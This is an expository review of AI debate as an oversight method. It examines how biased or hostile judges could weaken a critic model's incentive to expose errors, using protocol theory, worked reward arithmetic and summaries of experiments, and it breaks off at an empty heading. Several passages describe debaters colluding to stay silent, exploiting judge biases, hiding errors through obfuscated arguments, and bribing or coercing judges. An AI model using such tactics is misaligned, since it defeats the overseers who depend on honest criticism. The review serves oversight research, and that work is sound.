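# Biased and hostile judges in AI debate, and their effect on the critic

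## How a judge can influence the critic in an AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which is right. The judge can be a human or another model, and usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Researchers proposed debate as one answer to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems' work when it is too hard for them to check unaided. Much of today's training depends on people rating a model's answers. A rater who cannot tell a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one will reward both, so the model learns to write plausible proofs whether or not they are correct. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for showing the rater what is wrong with the first model's answer.

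A judge in an AI debate relies on the critic to point out errors. If the judge threatens or belittles the critic, the critic may point out fewer of them, and the judge will then decide on worse information. No published experiment appears to have put a hostile judge into an oversight debate and scored the resulting criticism, so the available evidence is indirect. Experiments that tell debaters which way a judge leans can show whether that knowledge changes what they argue, but not what hostile remarks would do. Theory can show whether a critic that plays to win still gains anything by criticising before a biased judge, though real models may not play that way. Experiments on judges show how far their rulings depart from the merits, but not how critics respond. Tests of rudeness and threats do measure how language models respond, but mostly outside debate. Training runs show what a critic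 learns from a flawed judge, but the flaw is usually something other than hostility.

### The debate game and its roles

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the game in its simplest form. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is constant-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical claim. They hoped that, where it holds, each agent does best by telling the truth convincingly and bringing up whatever its opponent missed.

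In some later versions of AI debate, one debater, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, while the other, the critic, tries to find and expose errors in it. Suppose the question asks for all real solutions of x³ = 4x. The proposer divides both sides by x to get x² = 4, and concludes that the solutions are 2 and −2. The critic should point out that dividing by x is invalid when x could be zero, and that this step loses the solution x = 0. The judge may not have noticed the error, but can check the critic's claim by substituting x = 0 into the original equation.

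Irving and colleagues wrote a debate of two moves as a logical formula. With *a* for the answer, *c* for the criticism and *H* for the judge's ruling on question *q*, it reads:

∃*a* ∀*c* : *H*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 1

Under this formula, the proposer wins if it can find an answer that the judge still accepts after every possible criticism. The judge doesn't have to consider every criticism, because a critic that plays well will make one that works if one exists. With enough moves and perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains every problem whose solution such a judge could check directly and, most theorists believe, many more. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly. If the critic holds some criticisms back, an answer only has to survive the ones the critic actually makes, so the answer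 with two solutions can pass.

To measure what the critic contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave this baseline its name in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge asks it questions. If a consultant claims that x³ = 4x has only two solutions, 2 and −2, the missing solution, zero, comes up only if the judge thinks to ask about it. A debate whose critic has stopped raising errors is close to a consultancy, and may be worse, because the judge in a consultancy knows that nobody has checked the answer. Michael and colleagues suggested that a debater's claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even if no further evidence appears. A judge whose hostility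 has silenced the critic could therefore treat the silence as evidence for the wrong answer.

Debate also needs a critic that is good enough to help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests of proposer-critic debate on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, debate did significantly better than consultancy. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judges verified much less once the transcript included a critic. So a judge can fail to use good criticism even if it isn't hostile, and a fall in the judge's accuracy does not by itself prove that the criticism got worse. Testing that requires scoring the criticism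 itself: how many real errors the critic exposes, how precisely, and with how few false accusations. For example, a critic scores well if it points out that the division fails at zero. Calling the solution "not fully rigorous" is imprecise, and attacking the root −2 is a false accusation.

### Verdicts, remarks and sanctions

A judge can affect the critic through its verdicts, what it says during the debate, and the sanctions it imposes. These reach the critic at different times, and a protocol can block one without blocking the others.

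A judge with a verdict bias rules for the proposer whatever the critic has shown, but if the judge stays silent until the end, this bias cannot affect what the critic writes in that debate. What a language model writes depends on its weights (the numbers set by training), its instructions and the transcript so far, and none of these contains the coming verdict. In the debate over x³ = 4x, the critic is therefore exactly as likely to point out the missing zero under a hostile judge as under a fair one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) relied on this separation between arguments and verdicts by giving the same debates to different judge models, whose accuracy differed although the arguments were the same.

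Over many debates, a judge's verdicts influence the critic because training turns them into rewards. If mentioning the zero loses more often than some other line of attack, training will push the critic towards the other line. A similar shift occurred in preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the critic soon dominated the game by writing at length for a judge that favoured long texts. A judge's preferences can also affect which arguments the critic presents without any training. In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues had each debater draft an argument 16 times, and another model, prompted to optimise for the judge's approval, chose which draft to use. If such a model shared a judge's dislike of objections, it could discard the draft that mentions the zero before the judge saw it.

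Verdict bias can also influence the critic through a description of the judge in its instructions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' positions on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own position, and asked which side it preferred to defend. The models tended to pick the side that the described judge would favour. The judge that actually ruled had instructions to remain objective, so the description alone produced the shift. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a critic, because the questions had no correct answers and the models were choosing a side. A critic's side is fixed, so the description could only lead it to argue that side less fully.

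A debater might also learn about the judge from earlier debates. Irving and colleagues allowed for this but argued that it leaves optimal play unchanged, because a debater in a repeated zero-sum game loses nothing by treating each debate as separate. Their argument concerns how two debaters can affect each other over time, and it takes the judge's standard as given. It therefore does not cover a debater that learns from old transcripts which arguments a particular judge punishes.

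The judge's remarks influence the critic faster, because they join the transcript that the critic reads before its next turn. If the judge writes after the critic's first turn that the critic is being pedantic and wasting the proposer's time, the critic may repeat its point and add the substitution that proves it. It may also apologise, reduce the objection to a question of presentation, or drop it. If it weakens or drops the objection, the judge loses the same information whether or not the model feels anything. Remarks can also be useful, since a critic that reads "I do not see why zero matters" learns what to explain next. Any test of hostility therefore has to compare a hostile remark with a civil one of the same content, because a comparison with silence would mix the effect of the insult with the effect of the information.

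Sanctions are penalties that the judge or the rules impose on a debater, such as lost reward, lost turns or removal. Some damage criticism mechanically. If the judge takes away the critic's second turn, even a model that resists pressure cannot answer when the proposer dismisses zero as a trivial case. The threat of a sanction acts through what the critic reads, either a remark during the debate or rules given beforehand. Ordinary protocols already contain such rules. Michael and colleagues told their AI debaters that altering a quotation would bring immediate disqualification, a penalty for conduct that a program can check. They dropped a broader rule from the original proposal, that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge cannot always settle whether someone lied. A judge who penalized the critic for each objection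 that looked wrong would face the same difficulty, and would penalize some correct objections that the judge had failed to follow.

### Which protocols let the judge speak

In the original game, the judge only reads the finished debate. Three experiments from 2023 and 2024 handled the judge's speech differently from one another. They are now dated, as their AI debaters were GPT-4 and other models of that period, and none was designed to study a hostile judge.

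Michael and colleagues let the judge communicate the most with the debaters. Their main debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge opened by stating how probable each answer seemed. After each round, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions, demands and interpretation, and posted new probabilities that both debaters saw. Judges were right in 84% of these debates and in 74% of the consultancies with human consultants. The team let the judge talk because, in pilot debates where the judge could not, debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, and judges had basic confusions that no one cleared up. Keeping the judge silent therefore protects the critic from the judge's influence but can leave both sides confused.

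Talking could also lead to frustration. The team reviewed failed sessions together, and its tips for consultancy advised both judges and debaters to "Hide your frustration." A separate tip on handling AI debaters recommended instructions such as "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you," a conditional threat aimed at the form of the reply. Both tips are practical advice from participants, not measurements of how frustration or threats affected the arguments.

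One transcript that the team published shows a human debater resisting a judge's mistaken remark. The judge called the debater's evidence "a little sketchy" for not mentioning weapons, and gave the debater's answer a 30% chance of being correct. The debater asked whether the judge was serious and pointed to the quotation that mentions the weapons. The judge admitted the error, moved to 60%, and ended at 99% for the debater's answer, which was correct. This is a single case that the team picked for its interest, and a language model prone to sycophancy (agreeing with others at the expense of accuracy) might have given way. The judges in this experiment were also unusually open, starting with both answers between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies judges who start with beliefs of their own. Its finding,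 stated in the title, concerns the judge's opinion rather than the effect on the critic.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether what the judge says matters. Language models debated questions of the same kind for three rounds. In the static version, the judge read the finished transcript and decided. In the interactive version, the judge could add a statement to the transcript after each round, which both debaters could see. In the main comparison, human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 54% with consultancy. Human judges were equally accurate in the static and interactive versions, and model judges did worse when the debate included a judge's questions.

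This result does not prove that remarks are harmless, because the judges were asking questions to find the right answer, and the experiment compared their accuracy, not the quality of the arguments before and after a remark. The error analysis is more concerning, because weak arguments on the correct side were already the main cause of failure before anyone had put that side under pressure. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

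Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate produced more accurate judges than consultancy on all of them, but compared with a judge answering alone, its results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The judge could ask questions in consultancy but was silent in debate, because Khan and colleagues had found no gain from interaction. The debaters were also not trained on the verdicts, so the judge's disposition could have affected them only if their instructions described it.

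*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing the rebuttal rounds did not measurably change the judges' performance, and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. If the critic writes only once, before the judge has written anything, a hostile remark from the judge comes too late to change the critique. A biased verdict can still change later critiques if the critic is in training and the verdict sets its reward.

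## Theory: when a biased judge removes the incentive to criticise

If a judge's bias lowers a critic's training reward by the same amount whatever the critic writes, the difference in reward between pointing out a real error and making a groundless complaint stays the same. If the bias shrinks this difference, the critic has less reason to look for real errors. Most theory of debate does not separate the two cases, because it assumes that the judge rules correctly once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to something simple.

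### Why honesty should win before a competent judge

Irving and colleagues illustrated their argument with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If a better answer than Alice's exists, Bob can win by naming it, so with perfect play Alice wins only by opening with the best answer.

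Bob has a reason to criticise because the reward is constant-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, and concluded that this would make matters worse. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

The argument needs a judge who can do the following:

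- Give up a false belief. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation must still be able to win. People are prone to belief bias, which means rating an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.
- Check the last step of a long argument. In a dispute over a proof of thousands of pages, the debaters narrow the disagreement to one inference, and the judge has to check that inference even if it contains unfamiliar terms.
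- Accept that one exposed flaw is enough, even when the opponent's other points sound convincing. Competitive debating between people works differently, since it penalises a side that leaves arguments unanswered.
- Punish statements that the opponent has shown to be misleading, and reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.
- Reach a settled opinion by the end. If every new statement swings the judge to the other side, the debate has not worked.

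A judge hostile to the critic may hold on to the proposer's false claim, or dismiss a flaw because the rest of the answer looks sound. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. Even judges with no known hostility often fail to do so. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest judge model got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In training, a critic that correctly identified the flaw in such a debate would still have received the reward for a loss.

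If a judge rejects every criticism, every answer wins, right or wrong, and nothing the critic writes affects its reward. Irving and colleagues inferred from their result on PSPACE that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' own ability limits debate. They left open whether people are above it. One of the remedies they suggested for belief bias was a majority vote among several judges. This would cancel errors that differ from judge to judge but preserve a bias that most of them share.

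"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, so debate made a weak judge much more accurate. With random pixels the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9. The rules probably caused this, because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A gap where an 8 has a stroke would have disproved an 8, but the honest debater had no way to show it.

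### A judge with a biased starting belief

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled the game in more detail. Chance selects a state of the world, which both debaters observe. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns making arguments. The judge may run one check on the world, and then divides a constant-sum reward between the debaters. The judge has no aims of its own, and if it interjects, the model treats it as a "chance" player that follows a fixed rule. A judge who insults every critic that objects would fit this description, but in the model the insult changes the critic's best play only if it changes the rewards or the available moves.

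Most of Kovařík and Carey's results concern feature debate, a simplified version of debate in which the world is a list of facts and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. An unbiased judge starts with beliefs that match how often each state of the world occurs, updates them correctly on every fact revealed, and then calculates the expected answer. Kovařík and Carey proposed modelling a biased judge as one who starts with wrong beliefs but updates and calculates in the same way. They left the consequences for future research, but some follow from equations they had already derived.

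The clearest case is a yes-or-no question on which each fact is independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey express the judge's belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to "yes". A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has about 1.4. On this scale, evidence simply adds up:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for "yes" − evidence for "no"

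A biased starting belief adds a constant to this sum. Each debater still does best by presenting its strongest evidence, so the bias doesn't affect the quality of the arguments, but it does change the answers. Kovařík and Carey proved that this kind of debate has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone), in which both debaters answer with the probability the judge will end up with. If the judge starts out biased, that probability includes the bias, and so will the answers of well-trained debaters.

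More evidence can overcome a bias of this kind. A feature debate always reaches the truth if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on. This holds even if the judge starts with a wrong belief, as long as the judge has not ruled out the truth completely, because by the end the judge has nothing left to guess. In the debate over x³ = 4x, substituting x = 0 settles the question whatever the judge believed before. Shorter debates are more vulnerable. A debater who truthfully claims that ten facts all hold may have to reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Kovařík and Carey presented such failures as worst cases but noted that they might become the norm with a biased judge.

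Extra turns help less if the judge discounts what the critic reveals. A judge who reads "zero also works" but will not substitute zero to check has failed to update, and their proposal for a biased judge does not fix this failure.

Kovařík and Carey also warned that debaters might bribe or coerce the judge. They observed that a debater need not be able to carry out a threat as long as the judge believes it can. Similarly, if the critic's behaviour reflects an expected penalty, a judge's threat can suppress criticism even if the judge never imposes the penalty. A judge's threat may also be more credible than a debater's, since the judge controls the reward.

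### What judge error prover-estimator debate tolerates

Later theory made the critic's task easier without making the judge's errors less harmful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addressed the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides an error where neither side can find it. For example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one interval must contain a factor, but finding it could take an impractical amount of computation. If her opponent, Bob, can win only by pointing to the false claim, he loses.

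In this protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is. Alice then picks one subclaim and asserts that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate repeats this procedure on the chosen subclaim, and continues until the judge rules directly on the last one. In each round, Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. Bob can therefore protect himself by spreading his doubt sensibly over the subclaims, without knowing which one is false.

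The protocol tolerates some error in Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that majority would take wrong answers about a quarter of the favourable studies, so the claim is stable with ρ = 4. An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, so the protocol may reject some true claims. A dishonest prover loses on average whether or not the argument is stable.

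This tolerance does not extend to a biased judge. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the judge's ruling and treats the ruling as correct. The theorems also define the right answer to the whole question in terms of the judge's answers to its smallest parts. If the judge calls a faulty step sound, an argument that depends on that step counts as correct. The theorems guarantee that training will lead the prover to the conclusion this judge would reach by examining everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they hope future protocols will reduce.

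Charlie Steiner raised a case close to that of a hostile judge in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Suppose judges always rate negative claims as improbable and positive claims as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can phrase them to suit the bias. Bob could try to predict and state the judge's biased probabilities, but these may be inconsistent with one another. Alice can then catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself. Irving called this a big issue and replied that systematic bias can make even the full examination unsafe, whether or not debate is a good shortcut to it. Criticisms are mostly negative claims, so a judge biased against negative claims is also biased against critics, even unintentionally.

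*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates random errors, which should average out over training, from systematic ones, which will not, and leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable. Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, proposed a rule that would tolerate a small amount. Bob, the critic, may overrule the judge on up to a small fraction ε of all questions, and he chooses which ones. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice then wins only with an argument that would survive that many errors. Whether the rule works depends on which set of questions the fraction is measured over. Judges may err rarely on the questions people normally ask but often on the unusual ones that trained debaters steer towards. If a judge leans against the critic on most questions, the errors would exceed any small ε.

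*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives debaters stronger guarantees. Honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the protocol works on each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. The protocol still treats human judgement as a black box, asking for rulings without examining how the judge reaches them. The paper argues that debate protocols cannot improve much further until theorists relax this assumption, which all earlier theoretical work shares.

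### An example of bias and incentive

An example with invented numbers shows how a verdict bias can weaken the incentive to criticise. Suppose a fair judge rules for the critic with probability 0.80 if the alleged error is real and 0.20 if it is not. The critic's reward is its probability of winning, and the proposer's is 1 minus that probability, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Finding a real error instead of making a groundless complaint then raises the critic's reward by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

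First suppose that the judge deducts 0.10 from the critic's reward whatever the critic does. Reporting a real error now earns 0.70 and making a groundless complaint earns 0.10, so the gap is still 0.60. The critic's best option stays the same because every option has lost the same amount. Many training methods also subtract the average reward before they adjust the model, which would cancel the deduction.

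Suppose instead that the judge leans against the critic. As in Kovařík and Carey's equation, the bias adds a constant in log-odds, but here it shifts the probability of a verdict rather than a belief. The fair judge's 0.80 has log-odds of about 1.39. Subtracting 2 gives −0.61, or a probability of 0.35. The same shift takes 0.20 down to 0.03. Both probabilities fall, but the lower one can fall by at most 0.20, so the gap between them narrows from 0.60 to 0.32.

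| Judge's bias (shift in log-odds) | Critic wins if the error is real | Critic wins if it is not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against the critic | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 2 against the critic | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 for the critic | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 4 for the critic | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Bias in the critic's favour reduces the benefit of accuracy just as much as bias against it. With a shift of 2 in its favour, the critic wins 65% of the time with baseless complaints, and accuracy raises that by only 32 percentage points. The critic would have no reason to keep quiet, but its incentive to be accurate would be weaker. A judge who tries to make up for past hostility by favouring the critic could therefore lower the quality of criticism again.

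A gap of 0.06 would still be enough for a critic that played perfectly, because alleging a real error wins more often than alleging anything else. In practice, training has to estimate the gap from a limited number of debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about older protocols for recursive debate, where the honest side's advantage is so small that training might run an enormous number of debates before the critic caught a single flaw. Using the numbers in the table, distinguishing the two win rates with the same statistical confidence takes about three times as many debates under a shift of 2 as under a fair judge, and about 19 times as many under a shift of 4. When the gap is small, other things that affect the verdict, such as length or tone, can have more influence on what the critic learns.

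Bias against the critic weakens the proposer's incentive to be right as well. If the critic always attacks, a correct answer wins 80% of the time before a fair judge and a wrong one 20%, so being right is also worth 0.60 to the proposer. Under a shift of 2 against the critic, being right is worth 0.32. If the critic stops attacking altogether, the proposer gets the same reward for right and wrong answers.

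### Adding a sanction for failed criticism

So far the critic has had nothing to lose by attacking. Suppose now that it receives 1 if it attacks and wins, pays a sanction *s* if it attacks and loses, and receives 0 if it stays silent. With a probability *p* of winning, an attack is worth *p* − *s*(1 − *p*). This is better than silence only if

*p* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

With *s* = 0.5, criticising is worthwhile only if the critic has a better than one-in-three chance of winning. With the fair judge, it has that chance once it is at least 22% sure that the error is real. If the judge's log-odds shift by 2 against the critic, it has to be about 94% sure. With *s* = 1, the critic needs a better than even chance, which it never has with the biased judge, because even criticism of a real error wins only 35% of the time. A critic that responds to these rewards will therefore not point out even the errors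 it is certain of.

The condition also shows which sanctions are reasonable, because it is equivalent to requiring that the odds of winning, *p*/(1 − *p*), be greater than *s*. Before the fair judge, the odds are 4 for a real error and 0.25 for a groundless complaint, so any sanction between 0.25 and 4 deters the groundless complaint and permits the real one. Under the shift of 2, that range runs from about 0.03 to 0.54. Setting *s* = 1 would therefore be sensible with a fair judge, but under this shift it would deter the critic from raising even real errors.

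Some sanction is still useful. Without one, the critic facing the fair judge does better to attack every answer, since it wins one time in five with a groundless complaint and gains nothing by staying silent. Kovařík and Carey give an example of the harm such complaints can do. A dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem, which the honest debater must spend a turn explaining away. By repeating the move, the dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience. A protocol can keep sanctions but limit their size and the grounds for them.

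A sanction that falls only on the critic also means that the two debaters' rewards no longer always add up to 1. They add up to 1 − *s* whenever the critic attacks and loses, but still to 1 when the critic stays silent, so the debaters as a pair do better if the critic avoids attacks that might fail. Suppose two debaters meet repeatedly and alternate roles, every answer contains a real error, and the judge is biased against the critic by 2. Without a sanction, each debater averages 0.50 per debate whether they attack each other or not. With *s* = 0.5, they average about 0.34 if they attack and 0.50 if they leave each other's answers alone. Kovařík and Carey described this arrangement as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." Irving and colleagues' argument that repeated play makes no difference to the best strategy no longer applies, because it holds only for a zero-sum game.

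Adding the critic's sanction to the proposer's reward would restore the constant sum and remove the joint gain from silence. But the critic would still stay silent, because neither its expected reward for attacking nor its reward of 0 for silence would change. Constant-sum reward therefore protects criticism only if the critic loses as much by staying silent as by making a failed attack.

A critic may also stay silent after the judge's bias is gone. Training can reward only the attacks a critic tries, so a critic that has stopped attacking would get no reward for criticism, even from a fairer judge. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle without a hostile judge, in which two debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none to practise on, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying.

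In the example, the critic can only attack or stay silent, but in practice it could also gamble. Irving and colleagues noted that a Go player who is behind often starts a risky fight, because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. A critic that expects to lose before a biased judge is in a similar position. It might search harder for a subtle flaw, which would help the judge, or it might make a misleading accusation. Irving and colleagues suggested that graded scores, instead of a win or loss, would discourage moves that increase the risk and worsen the expected result.

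The example also assumes that the critic responds to reward and knows how the judge rules. During training, the critic can learn this from its rewards, though if it faces many judges it learns mainly about their average. Some critics have learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of stopping their criticism. Outside training, the critic would have to learn how the judge rules from the transcript or from its instructions, and instructions were enough to sway Carro and colleagues' models. The example does not include hostile remarks. If an insult changes neither the verdict nor the sanction, every number above stays the same, and any effect on the criticism has to come from how language models respond to hostile text.

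## Experiments on how judges discount one side's arguments

A judge may rule against a critic because the criticism is weak, or because the judge gives it less weight than it deserves. To tell these apart, researchers use questions with known answers and change something that shouldn't affect the ruling. They can keep one side's words fixed while changing how its opponent presents the case, or show the same debates to judges with different beliefs. In these experiments, judges have discounted one side's arguments anywhere from slightly to almost totally, depending mostly on what caused the discount.

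### When the opponent changes its style

The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* changed only the presentation of one side. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models write debates about them. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Each side gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles:

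- Anchoring, which keeps returning to a fact from the opening and measures all later evidence against it.
- Verbosity, which makes the case longer by adding a second reason with its own supporting facts.
- Jargon, which describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Fallacy, which relies on an error of reasoning such as a false dilemma or a straw man.

They applied every style to each side in turn, in two versions. Together with one plain debate per story, this made 68 debates. The other side's speeches stayed the same word for word, so if the altered side wins more often, judges must be giving the same opposing argument less credit.

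In the main study, 369 people each read one debate and chose the side they believed was accusing the real culprit. On average, altering one side's style moved choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the plain version of a debate split its readers evenly, the unaltered side would now win about 41% of the time. The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none of the four was statistically significant alone. Verbosity is also a doubtful example of bias, because the longer version contained an extra relevant reason that a judge could fairly give some weight.

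The researchers first had six language models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model changed its ruling towards the altered side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of styles that had already worked on some judge, and unfiltered jargon or verbosity might have less effect. But training also selects arguments that win, so the figure may be a fair guide to what a trained debater could achieve.

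Near an even split, a shift of 8.6 percentage points is about 0.35 in log-odds. In the invented example of a critic's rewards, a bias of this size against the critic would reduce the advantage of finding a real error over making a groundless complaint only from 0.60 to 0.59. An opponent's style could therefore make the critic lose some debates while barely weakening its incentive to be accurate, but both debaters would have a reason to learn the style.

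Speaking order may matter more than style, and a critic usually speaks second because it needs an answer to criticise. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so this comparison is between two stories and two different ones. The stories in which the accuser spoke second do not seem to have been harder, since the six models made 8 correct rulings out of 12 on their plain debates and 5 out of 12 on those of the other two stories. Four stories are still too few to establish how large the effect is. Khan and colleagues swapped the debaters' positions to guard against this kind of bias.

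Few participants noticed the altered style. Of those who read an altered debate, 30% correctly identified the altered side afterwards and 11% identified the style. Those who identified the altered side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. They may have discounted that side because they recognised the style, but the researchers asked about bias only after the ruling, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Participants who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations.

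### When the judge does not check the criticism

A judge can also waste good criticism by failing to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debates in which a proposer answered programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then ruled the answer right or wrong. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are right.

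The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge ruled correctly, and recorded how often it worked through the problem itself rather than only summarising what the debaters wrote. The table compares this rate with the change in the judge's score.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
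| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge decided whether to believe the critic's objection instead of checking it. In the debate over x³ = 4x, such a judge would note that the critic mentions a third solution and the proposer does not, and then decide whom to believe without trying zero in the equation. Checking fell most when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement, to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and could be off by 10 to 13 points, too little to explain the largest falls.

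The critic's opening barely changed how often these two judges accepted wrong answers. The rate rose by 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B and fell by 0.6 for Qwen3-4B, whereas it fell by 35.0 and 20.5 points in the first two pairings of the table. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many right answers to puzzles it could not solve itself when there was no critic, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of such answers by 33.3 points. A critic that can agree with the proposer is therefore useful to a judge that is too suspicious.

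The two failing judges may have undervalued the criticism, or the criticism may have been of little use. In both pairings the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a judge that adopted the critic's view would have gained nothing. Checking the criticism might still have helped, because a counterexample can be valid even if the critic is often wrong. Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairings, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The judge's strength also affects the result. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the original judge in the first pairing's code debates, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help to spot wrong answers.

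One follow-up experiment suggests that a good critic can make rulings less dependent on the judge's instructions. The judge originally had instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to demand a concrete failing input before ruling an answer wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When the researchers removed these and a related instruction for Qwen3.5-35B, its score rose by 8.2 points in consultancy and by 1.4 in debate, though the debate gain could be chance. Debate still scored 7.3 points higher than consultancy, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate of its advantage for this pairing. None of the instructions was hostile to the critic, though, and instructions to distrust objections might do more damage.

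In the three successful pairings, the judge made the same ruling with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. If pressure from a judge had ruined the critic's rebuttals but not its opening, the rulings would hardly have changed. An experiment that scores only the judge's accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in the quality of rebuttals. The result may not hold for tasks where the critic needs several turns to present its evidence, such as debates over a text that the judge has not read. The researchers also measured the effect of rebuttals on rulings, not on training, and debaters may still learn something from rebuttals that change no ruling.

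### When the judge already believes one side

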